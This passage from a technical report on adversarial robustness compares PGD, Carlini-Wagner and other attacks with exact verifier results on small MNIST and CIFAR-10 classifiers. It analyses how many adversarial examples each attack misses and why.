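| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
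| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The two rows for the large convolutional network are exact for most purposes, with one unresolved image at ε = 0.1 and seven at ε = 0.3. PGD missed a smaller share of adversarial examples on this network than on the small one at ε = 0.1, but a larger share at ε = 0.3 (34% against 21%), so network size alone doesn't explain how many examples PGD misses.

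For the small convolutional network trained with PGD, the verifier found adversarial examples for 11 images that PGD had missed, but it left 300 images unresolved. PGD may therefore have missed anywhere from 3% to half of the vulnerable images.

The range is widest for the network with one hidden layer, which was trained with a semidefinite program. The verifier found adversarial examples that PGD missed for 285 images, but it left 1,645 unresolved. The incomplete verifier that Raghunathan and colleagues had built for this network certified 372 of the unresolved images as robust, which lowers the maximum error from 30.81% to 27.09% and the maximum share missed from 72% to 68%. The true figures are probably well below those maximums. After Tjeng and colleagues set most of the first layer's weights to zero, the adversarial error was between 15.03% and 18.26%. This is a different network, but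 its weights are close enough to the original's to suggest that most of the 1,645 images are robust.

The CIFAR-10 radii are multiples of 1/255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels. Both CIFAR-10 networks are poor classifiers, and the residual network misclassifies almost three-quarters of the unperturbed images. That leaves few correctly classified images to attack, so PGD's gap on this network is only 0.77 to 1.08 points, even though PGD missed around a fifth of the vulnerable images.

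A complete verifier with a time limit isn't always better than PGD at finding adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test on the small certified network at ε = 0.1 with two free solvers, Cbc and GLPK, in place of Gurobi. With Cbc, the verifier put the error between 4.30% and 4.82%, so it still found more than PGD, which showed an error of 4.11%. With GLPK, it ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and could show an error of only 3.50%.

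### Larger gaps on networks trained for easy verification

Two other studies report both PGD error and a verifier's bounds for similar networks. PGD misses adversarial examples in both studies, but how many it misses differs widely between them.

The largest gaps come from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018). Xiao and colleagues used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and a 40-step PGD attack whose step size and number of restarts the paper doesn't give. Their main networks have two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, like the small convolutional design above.

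They trained these networks on PGD examples. With that training alone, the verifier left 77 of the first 100 MNIST images unresolved at ε = 0.1, even with an hour per image. It certified 19 as robust and showed that 4 were not. To make verification easier, they added a penalty on large weights, removed weights close to zero, and removed ReLUs that were nearly always on or off. They then added a penalty on ReLUs that interval arithmetic couldn't show to be stable. With these changes, the verifier settled nearly every MNIST image. The paper reports accuracies, which the table converts to errors.

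| Dataset | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD error | Verifier's bounds | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.32% | 4.87% | 5.62–5.67% | 17–18% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.90% | 6.86% | 10.02–10.21% | 39–40% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.67% | 7.95% | 18.30–19.32% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 38.88% | 50.08% | 52.21–54.07% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 59.55% | 73.22% | 77.26–79.73% | 23–32% |

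At ε = 0.3, PGD missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable MNIST images. The network classifies over 97% of the original digits correctly. Based on PGD alone, its robust accuracy would be 92.05%, but the verifier found enough adversarial examples to show that it is at most 81.70%.

The penalty on unstable ReLUs doesn't seem to be the main reason PGD missed adversarial examples. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks with all the other changes but without this penalty, PGD still missed at least 15% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1, at least 32% at 0.2 and at least 56% at 0.3. The true shares may be higher, because the verifier left around 3% to 6% of the images unresolved.

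On the small certified network at ε = 0.3, PGD missed only 21%. The difference from PGD-trained networks may arise because training on PGD's examples makes a network harder for PGD in particular to attack, but the two studies may also have used different attack settings.

With the shorter time limit, the verifier left about a quarter of the images unresolved on the CIFAR-10 network without the stability penalty, at a radius of 8/255. It showed an error of 66.54%, less than the 68.72% PGD had already shown. PGD may well have missed many images here too, but we can't tell from these totals. For still larger networks, Xiao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first 1,000 images, so its error rates and PGD's don't cover the same images.

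### Smaller gaps with a stronger attack

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the main settings of their attack as 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The attack still misses some adversarial examples. For one handwritten 8, all ten restarts failed at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classifies as a 2.

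They computed the error rates with the MIP formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried to certify the image with a linear program, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable. Their verified error is therefore an upper bound on the true error, and the gap between it and PGD's error is the most that PGD could have missed.

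They compared two kinds of certified training. One uses bounds from linear programs, as most of the certified networks above do. The other, interval bound propagation, trains the network to have good bounds under plain interval arithmetic.

| Dataset | Training bound | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD error | Verified error | Share missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear program | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% | 6% |
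| MNIST | Linear program | 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% | 8% |
| MNIST | Linear program | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | 6% |
| MNIST | Interval | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 10% |
| MNIST | Interval | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 21% |
| MNIST | Interval | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 30% |
| MNIST | Interval | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear program | 2/255 | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% | 35% |
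| CIFAR-10 | Linear program | 8/255 | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 16% |

Not all of these networks are small. The study used three designs, which on CIFAR-10 have between about 8,300 and 230,000 hidden units.

Unresolved images could explain a good part of some gaps. Gowal and colleagues report 3 unresolved images at ε = 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3 for one small MNIST network with linear-program training. The MNIST gaps in the table for that kind of training are 12, 34 and 76 images. If the counts apply to those rows, unresolved images could account for a quarter of the gap at 0.1 and three-quarters at 0.3.

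The MNIST rows for interval training at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 share the same training radius and ordinary error, so they appear to describe a single network. That makes them better evidence about the effect of the radius than four separately trained networks. The possible gap grows from 0.58 points at 0.2 to 1.93 at 0.3 and 4.54 at 0.4, but some of this growth may come from the solver, which tends to leave more images unresolved when the ball is larger.

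At ε = 0.3, the results for linear-program training suggest that attack strength matters a great deal. The two networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at this radius had true errors of about 24% and 26%, which their PGD attack underestimated by 4.4 and 3.1 points. Gowal and colleagues' network has a similar error, at most 26.92%, but their attack underestimated it by no more than 0.76 points. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts would probably have found many of the examples that Tjeng and colleagues' attack missed.

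Gowal and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they also attacked their large CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255 with only 20 steps and no restarts. This network is probably the one in the last row of the table. The weaker attack produced an error of 60.1%, compared with 65.23% for the full attack and a verified error of 67.96%. If it is the same network, the weaker attack missed between 35% and 45% of the vulnerable images, while the full attack missed at most 16%.

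## How close do attacks come to the smallest adversarial perturbation?

The share of images that PGD misses depends on ε, but researchers can avoid choosing an ε by comparing distances. For each image, a verifier finds the minimum distortion and an attack finds the closest adversarial example it can. The attack's overshoot is the difference between the two distances. On small networks, good attacks overshoot by 2% to 13% on average. An attack can overshoot by this little and still miss a tenth or more of the vulnerable images, as PGD did in the tests by Tjeng and colleagues.

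### Attacks that minimise distance

PGD at a fixed radius doesn't measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because nothing in its update keeps the image close to the original within the ball. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, defines a minimum-distance attack as one that minimises the size of the perturbation subject to the network misclassifying the image. Gradient descent can't use that condition directly, because an image is either misclassified or not, so the condition provides no gradient to follow.

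The Carlini-Wagner attack gets around this with a penalty. To push an image x towards a chosen wrong label, it looks for an image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

Here d is the distance, and g is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the chosen label's score, or zero if the chosen label already has the highest score. The weight c sets how much misclassification matters relative to distance.

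Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe a further problem with the l-infinity distance in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Only the largest change counts, so if one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent reduces only the first. The second change then becomes the largest, and the search can swing back and forth between them. Their l-infinity attack therefore works in rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one.

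One run of a minimum-distance attack covers every radius ε. If it returns a distance of 0.08, it has succeeded for every ε from 0.08 upwards. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that PGD needs a new run for each ε. On 1,000 MNIST images with 100 restarts, their minimum-distance attack took 1,613 seconds to cover five radii, and PGD took 3,825.

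In the one-pixel network from the start of this report, the original pixel is 0.5 and the margin reaches zero at about 0.594 on the right and at 0.25 on the left, so the minimum distortion is about 0.094. An attack that starts at 0.5 and follows the slope goes left and returns a distance of 0.25. For any ε between 0.094 and 0.25, the ball contains an adversarial example that this attack misses.

### Ten digits and nine wrong labels

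Carlini, Katz and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind, using the Carlini-Wagner attack instead of PGD. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They used the attack and then Reluplex to change each of ten test images so that the network gave it each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 runs. They repeated this with the l1 norm and on a copy of the network that was adversarially trained as Madry and colleagues recommend. The table covers only the runs that Reluplex finished.

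| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The percentages in the last column seem to be relative to the attack's distance. If the exact distance is 11.6% shorter than the attack's distance, then the attack's distance is about 13% longer than the minimum. This fits the study's conclusion that the attack comes within 6.6% to 13% of optimal. Carlini and colleagues set aside the ordinary network's l1 result because only six runs finished.

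In the l-infinity norm, Reluplex also ran out of time on 52 of the 90 runs for the ordinary network. The published averages imply that the attack's mean distance in these unfinished runs was about 0.078, nearly twice the 0.042 in the finished ones. The overshoot on this network is therefore known only for the cases with nearby adversarial examples. The mean reduction over all 90 runs was 6.0%. The true reduction is probably larger, because for unfinished runs this figure uses the shortest distance Reluplex had found before it stopped.

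The attack often did much worse than average. The closest adversarial example was often 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found, so the attack's perturbation was 43% to 67% larger than necessary. In these cases gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. If the attack did badly on an image for one label, it often did badly for others. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's. Ninety runs on ten images are therefore much weaker evidence than runs on ninety images would be, and another ten digits might give a different average.

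Carlini and colleagues argue that the averages support the claim that first-order attacks are "universal". The averages show that a gradient-based attack usually gets close to the smallest perturbation, but in the bad cases it missed a much nearer adversarial example.

Their averages are also for attacks aimed at chosen labels, while robust accuracy depends only on the nearest of the nine wrong labels. The best of the nine attack runs overshoots the true minimum by no more than the run aimed at the nearest label, but the averages don't show how far that run overshoots.

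*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) reports a less favourable figure for the same attack. Its verifier, GeoCert, starts in the linear piece of the network that contains the original image and explores neighbouring pieces, nearest first, until it reaches one where the classification changes. On MNIST, the l2 (straight-line) distances it found were on average 31.6% shorter than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which means the attack's distances were about 46% longer than necessary. This figure appears only in a caption to some example images, so it deserves less weight than a full experiment. The exact distances look sound, since GeoCert and a MIP verifier gave the same averages to three decimal places on 128 images and two small networks.

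### Adversarial training and the minimum distortion

Exact distances can show whether adversarial training makes a network more robust or only makes its adversarial examples harder to find. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 image-label pairs for which Reluplex finished on both the normally trained and the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose by almost the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18, so the attack alone would have been enough to estimate the improvement on these pairs.

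In 7 of the 35 pairs, the minimum distortion was smaller on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average. The factor of 4.2 may not hold for other pairs, because Reluplex finished on the ordinary network mostly when an adversarial example was close by, and those pairs may have had the most room for improvement.

Reluplex finished more than twice as many l-infinity runs on the adversarially trained network, even though the distances were about five times as long. Carlini and colleagues checked whether this network used its ReLUs less by counting the units that switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example. They found no significant difference. But this count compares only two points, so adversarial training may still have reduced the number of unstable ReLUs.

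### Eighteen networks and seven attacks

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine networks per dataset, combining three designs with three kinds of training: ordinary, PGD, and PGD with the stability penalty and pruning of Xiao and colleagues. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and all but one of the designs had a single hidden layer. They chose designs on which the solver could finish, although this lowered accuracy. The best MNIST network classified 95.9% of the digits correctly, and the best CIFAR-10 network classified only 55.8% of the photographs correctly.

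Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on every image and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. They then used MIPVerify, a program by Tjeng and colleagues, to search for the true minimum in the l-infinity norm, with up to two hours for the main search on each image. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. They published the adversarial examples from both the attacks and the solver as a dataset called UG100, so that others can compare new attacks with the true minimum.

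The smallest perturbations found by the pool of attacks were on average 4.09% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. Averages for individual networks ranged from 1.51% to 8.76% on MNIST and from 0.26% to 4.42% on CIFAR-10. For all six designs, the excess was larger after PGD training than after ordinary training. On one MNIST design, it was 8.76% after PGD training and 4.52% after ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues had found no such difference, but they had only one network of each kind and 35 pairs to compare.

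Marro and Lombardi also report that the overshoot was less than 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image file, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. Networks that are easy to fool do better on this measure because their distances are short. On one ordinary MNIST network, the pool overshot by 4.52% and 97% of the images had an overshoot below 1/255, compared with 81% on a PGD-trained network where the pool overshot by 2.48%.

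The attack distances also predict the exact ones well. A straight line fitted to the two had an average R² above 0.99 on both datasets. This means the overshoot is regular enough to correct for, but not necessarily small, since an attack that always overshot by exactly 50% would give a perfect fit, with an R² of 1. Marro and Lombardi tested this by fitting lines that only 1% of the exact distances should fall below, then trying them on images left out of the fit. With their strongest attack settings, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the exact distances fell below the line on every network. Such a line gives a useful estimate of the minimum distortion, but not a certificate, and fitting it requires exact distances for the same network.

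### PGD alone and in the pool

Marro and Lombardi got distances from PGD by running it at a series of shrinking radii, then using binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeded. In the strongest setting, each run took 5,000 steps and an image could need up to 50 runs, so PGD had many more chances to succeed than in a test at one fixed radius. The table shows the average overshoot of each attack alone, at the strongest settings.

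| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven, closest result | 4.1% | 2.2% |

(The figure for the Basic Iterative Method on CIFAR-10 leaves out the 8% of images on which it found no adversarial example at any distance.)

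PGD alone overshot the smallest adversarial perturbation by almost three times as much as the pool on MNIST and almost nine times as much on CIFAR-10. More steps helped on MNIST, where PGD with 200 steps overshot by 16.2%. They made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the overshoot fell only from 20.2% with 200 steps to 19.4% with 5,000. DeepFool did far better on CIFAR-10. It repeatedly moves the image to where a linear approximation of the network places the nearest class boundary.

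The pool beats its best member because it takes the closest result for each image, and the attacks fail on different images. An attack with a poor average can therefore still improve the pool. On MNIST, the Brendel-Bethge attack alone did worse than PGD alone, but removing it raised the pool's overshoot from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack. Removing PGD raised the overshoot only to 4.26%, probably because the pool still contained the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly the same attack.

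For networks too large to verify, the closest adversarial example found by a large pool of attacks can also stand in for the exact answer. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. A perfect score means that an attack matches the pool's best results, but closer adversarial examples may exist that every attack in the pool missed.

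### Images without an exact distance

Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which MIPVerify didn't prove that it had reached the minimum. On average these were 11.95% of the images on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10, but on one CIFAR-10 network they were almost 44%. If the attacks do worse on images that are hard for the solver, the published averages are too low. For example, if the pool overshot by 20% on all the missing MNIST images, the overall average would be about 6% instead of 4.09%.

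The solver reached the minimum for every image on three of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, all of the same design. The pool's average overshoot was 2.5% on those three and 2.0% on the other six. Including the images for which the solver didn't reach the minimum would therefore probably not reveal a large overshoot on CIFAR-10, although the design with complete results may not be typical. None of the MNIST networks had complete results.

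### How a small overshoot can miss many images

Suppose an attack overshoots by the same fraction r on every image. If an image's minimum distortion is d, the attack returns (1 + r)d. At radius ε the attack misses the image if d is at most ε but (1 + r)d is greater than ε, which means that

ε/(1 + r) < d ≤ ε

With r = 4.09% and ε = 0.1, the attack misses only images whose minimum distortion lies between 0.0961 and 0.1, a band about 1/255 wide. If an image's minimum distortion is 0.05, the attack finds an adversarial example with distortion 0.052, well below ε.

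The number of misses therefore depends on how many images fall in the band. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images are vulnerable at ε = 0.1. With the same overshoot, the attack misses 4% of the vulnerable images if 4 of them are in the band, and 30% if 30 are.

More images fall in the band when the number of vulnerable images rises steeply around ε. If this number grows in proportion to ε^k, the attack misses a share 1 − (1 + r)^(−k) of the vulnerable images. The table gives this share for the pool's and PGD's average overshoots on MNIST.

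| Growth of vulnerable images | Missed at r = 4.09% (pool) | Missed at r = 10.98% (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| k = 2 | 7.7% | 18.8% |
| k = 3 | 11.3% | 26.8% |

The interval-trained MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic values of k. Its verified error rates, excluding digits it misclassified without any perturbation, imply that at most 2.8% of the test set is vulnerable at ε = 0.2, 6.4% at 0.3 and 13.2% at 0.4. If the true figures grow at a similar rate, k is between 2 and 2.5, and an attack with PGD's average overshoot would miss about a fifth of the vulnerable images. In the worst of the exact tests by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD missed 43%. At k = 2.5, that would require an overshoot of about 25%, which is more than PGD's average on either dataset. However, Tjeng and colleagues tested different networks, and their PGD attack may have been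 much weaker.

Real overshoots also vary from image to image. An attack that finds the exact minimum for nine images in ten and overshoots by 40% on the tenth would have an average overshoot of 4%. With k = 3, it would miss about 6% of the vulnerable images, compared with 11% for an attack that always overshoots by 4%. But at ε = 0.1, it could miss an image whose minimum distortion is only 0.072, while the constant-overshoot attack would miss nothing below 0.096.

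## Which adversarial examples does PGD miss, and why?

Most of the adversarial examples that PGD misses are for images whose minimum distortion is only slightly smaller than ε. PGD can also miss an example well inside the ε-ball if the search leads elsewhere from almost every starting point.

### Minimum distortion and success rate

Tjeng and colleagues examined PGD's misses on the four small convolutional networks that had certified training, one each for ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They sorted the vulnerable MNIST images by minimum distortion into 0.01-wide bins. Then they ran PGD from one random start per image and calculated its success rate in each bin.

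PGD was very successful when the minimum distortion was small, but on all four networks its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. This is what one would expect of an attack that tends to use slightly more distortion than the minimum.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that, at the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on networks trained for a larger ε, as long as the distortion was well below both training radii. Distance doesn't explain this, because if they attacked each network at the radius it was trained for, as seems likely, PGD could search further beyond the nearest adversarial example on the networks with a larger ε. Something else about those networks must make the search less reliable, but the experiment doesn't show what.

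A single start shows only whether PGD succeeded on each image, so the average over a bin estimates the average chance of success but not how that chance varies between images. Suppose PGD succeeds on half the images in a bin. It might have a 50% chance on every image, so that ten starts would miss only about one image in a thousand, or it might always succeed on half of them and never on the rest, so that restarts would be useless. A single start per image can't distinguish these cases. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that several starts per image would have given a better estimate.

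### Basins of attraction and restarts

PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, meaning the set of points from which its steps lead there. Let p be the share of the ball that these basins fill. One random start fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent starts all fail with probability

(1 − p)^k

The one-pixel network and Network A (the vulnerable one-input network) both have p = 0.2, so ten starts usually find their adversarial examples. If p is 0.0001, even a thousand starts miss 90% of the time.

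| p | 10 starts all miss | 1,000 starts all miss | 100,000 starts all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.7% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.000001 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90.5% |

Repeated failures show that p, the chance that a single PGD start succeeds, is probably not large. If p were 3/k, at least one of k starts would succeed about 95% of the time, so a thousand failures are good evidence that p is below 0.3%. But no number of failures can distinguish a tiny p from zero. p can be zero either because the ball contains no adversarial example or because it contains one that PGD can't reach from any start. Measuring p requires some successes, and one success already shows that the image is vulnerable.

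Tjeng and colleagues suggest that p should be larger when the minimum distortion is small because more of the ball then consists of adversarial examples, so their basins are probably larger too. This seems right but incomplete, because a basin can be much larger than the set of adversarial examples inside it. Suppose the margin is a linear function that gives all 784 pixels equal weight, ε is 0.1, and the minimum distortion is only 0.01. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, fewer than one in a million random points in the ball are adversarial examples. PGD still succeeds from every start because the gradient is the same everywhere. So p is 1, and it can be lower only if the margin is nonlinear.

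The one-pixel network has such a bend. At ε = 0.1, PGD moves the pixel right a fifth of the time and ends at a margin of −0.1. Otherwise it moves the pixel left and ends at 0.3. In a network with ten such pixels whose margin is the sum of the ten one-pixel margins, PGD moves each pixel independently, and the total is negative only if at least eight go right. About 0.008% of starting points lead to this, so a thousand starts would all miss 93% of the time. With twenty pixels, only about one start in 70 million succeeds. The minimum distortion is 0.094 in all these cases, so it doesn't determine p.

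Enlarging the ball slightly, to ε = 0.12, raises the share of successful starts from 0.008% to 22%. A pixel that goes right now ends at −0.46, and only four of the ten pixels have to do so. PGD only needs to find a negative margin, not the lowest one in the ball. Many mediocre local minimums are negative when the minimum distortion is well below ε, but PGD has to get nearly every important pixel right when it is close to ε. This would produce the sharp decline that Tjeng and colleagues found, though they didn't test whether it is the cause.

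### 100,000 similar results

The idea that PGD is nearly as good as any first-order attack rests partly on an experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs on each image ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation ball, but their final losses were all similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues noted that these runs didn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

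That caveat matters a lot because a sum of many small, independent outcomes is nearly always close to its average, so the runs would end at similar losses even if a much worse point existed. With a hundred copies of the one-pixel network at ε = 0.1, PGD would typically end at a margin of about 22, give or take 2. The end points would be far apart, because different pixels would go right in each run. The true minimum is −10, and 100,000 runs would almost certainly not come near it. Real networks aren't sums of independent pixels, but the example shows that a narrow spread of losses is weak evidence about the worst case.

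### A poor direction at the start

Carlini and colleagues used their exact results to examine individual failures of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which, like PGD, follows gradients. They found that in the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example.

They then moved the image a small step from the original towards the known nearest example and ran gradient descent from there. This time it reached that example. Taking random steps first didn't help much. They give no success rates for either test, so it is hard to say how general this is.

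The difference between the two kinds of step makes sense in 784 dimensions, where a random step typically moves the image towards or away from a given target by only about 1/28 of the step's length. A useful starting point can therefore be very close to the original image and still be hard to find by chance. The test can't serve as an attack, since it requires knowing the answer, but it shows that the gradients near the original image were usable from the right starting point.

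Some of the images on which the attack did badly for several labels didn't have unusually large minimum distortions. So some images seem to be hard for gradient descent for reasons other than distance, which again suggests that p varies a lot between images.

### Gradients over a region

If the slope at one point is misleading, an attack can use a slope computed over more of the ball. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this with the kind of bounds that verifiers use. Its interval attack puts a small box around the current image and computes two parallel linear functions that bound the network's output over the whole box. The attack then uses their shared slope, the "interval gradient", in place of the ordinary gradient. For example, if the bounds are 2x and 2x + 3, the interval gradient is 2. After a number of such steps, the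 attack runs ordinary PGD from the point it has reached.

Bounds over a very small box give the attack little more information than the gradient does, while bounds over a large box are loose and can slope in the wrong direction. The attack therefore enlarges the box until the bounds can no longer rule out a misclassification, and stops at about half of ε. On Network A, bounds over the whole ball slope down to the right, towards the adversarial example, even though following the gradient from the original input leads left.

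Wang and colleagues repeated the 100,000-start experiment on two MNIST images. PGD found no adversarial examples on either image, so its p was probably below 0.003% on these images. The interval attack, which takes interval steps first, found more than 50,000 from the same number of starts. This is a counterexample to the idea that no first-order attack does much better than PGD. But Wang and colleagues chose the two images at random from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how common such images are.

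For a broader comparison, they attacked three PGD-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 on 1,024 test images. The last column is recalculated from the success rates.

| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Interval attack | Gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% |

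Wang and colleagues claim an average relative gain of 47% over PGD. However, the 38% gain they list for the second network is relative to the Carlini-Wagner attack's 32.2%. Relative to PGD's 34.4%, the gain is 29%, which lowers the average over the three networks to about 45%. This correction is small, and the choice of PGD baseline matters much more.

On the networks without convolutions, all the attacks had the same amount of time, which allowed PGD about 7,200 and 42,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues describe PGD runs of 40 steps, so this may mean about 180 and 1,050 restarts, but they don't confirm that. They also don't say whether the attacks had equal time on the convolutional network, where the gain looks largest.

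### The same network under stronger attacks

That convolutional network is a public benchmark. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, released it and invited others to attack it at ε = 0.3, and they kept a leaderboard with entries up to 2021. Here are some of the results on the 10,000 test images:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one start, Carlini-Wagner loss | 93.04% |
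| PGD, 100 steps, one start, cross-entropy loss | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, Carlini-Wagner loss | 89.71% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, cross-entropy loss | 89.62% |
| Interval attack | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack (best entry) | 88.00% |

Wang and colleagues report an error of 7.2% under PGD, close to the 7.48% that the leaderboard lists for a single run. With 50 restarts, PGD raises the error to 10.38%. The interval attack's 11.58% is 61% higher than the reported PGD figure but only 12% higher than the figure with 50 restarts, so most of the gain on this network came from comparing the new attack with a weak version of PGD. The remaining gap of 1.2 percentage points still means that the interval attack broke at least 120 images on which all 50 restarts had failed.

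Wang and colleagues put the network's ordinary accuracy at 98.4%, so it misclassifies about 160 of the 10,000 images before any attack. The best entry on the leaderboard shows that at least 1,040 others are vulnerable. A single PGD run broke about 590 images, or at most 57% of the vulnerable ones. Fifty restarts still missed at least 15% of the vulnerable images, though they would have broken practically all of them if PGD had a 57% chance on each. The chance of success must therefore vary widely between images. PGD breaks many from almost any start and hardly ever succeeds on others, so restarts are useful for the images in between.

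Mądry and colleagues found similar effects when they tested a PGD-trained MNIST network. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a single 40-step run, 91.8% against a single 100-step run, 90.4% against 20 restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps. Some runs that fail after 40 steps would succeed with more steps, so p depends on the attack's settings as well as on the network and the image.

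### Searching one linear region at a time

An attack can also work without gradient descent. Within one linear piece, or region, of a ReLU network, a solver can find the nearest adversarial example exactly. There are too many regions to check them all, so Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, check a random selection. They start from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, pick random points nearby, and solve the problem in the region containing each point. When they find a closer adversarial example, they continue from there. They also search around a few worse examples, which makes the attack less likely to get stuck. With their settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

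A MIP solver computed the exact l2 distances for the first 50 MNIST test images on two tiny networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. The linear-region attack found the exact minimum for all 50 images on both networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated the distance by an average of 2.7% on the first network and 6.9% on the second, and by about 45% in the worst case on each. On the first network, it was close to the optimum for about 70% of the images, and most of the average error came from the other 30%.

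The attack was less reliable on bigger networks. On one adversarially trained MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, its result was more than 5% worse than the Carlini-Wagner attack's for 79 of 1,000 images. Croce and Hein ran it on those images six more times, each time starting from the previous result. Its results kept improving, but they ended up better than Carlini-Wagner's on only 24 of the 79. Choosing regions at random also misses some adversarial examples, and gradient descent often did better on these images.

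The largest gap comes from a later version of the attack that runs on GPUs. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* describes this version, which also uses different starting points. For each of several wrong classes, the attack finds the nearest training image that the network puts in that class, then moves in a straight line from that image toward the original until it reaches the class boundary. It therefore starts from an adversarial example, usually a distant one, and searches around it for closer ones. PGD starts inside the ball and has to move out of the correct class.

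The test used 500 MNIST images and three networks with the same design but different training. These are the robust accuracies that each attack left in the l2 norm:

| Training | l2 radius | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 16.8% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| PGD, l2 | 2.5 | 46.8% | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| PGD, l-infinity | 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

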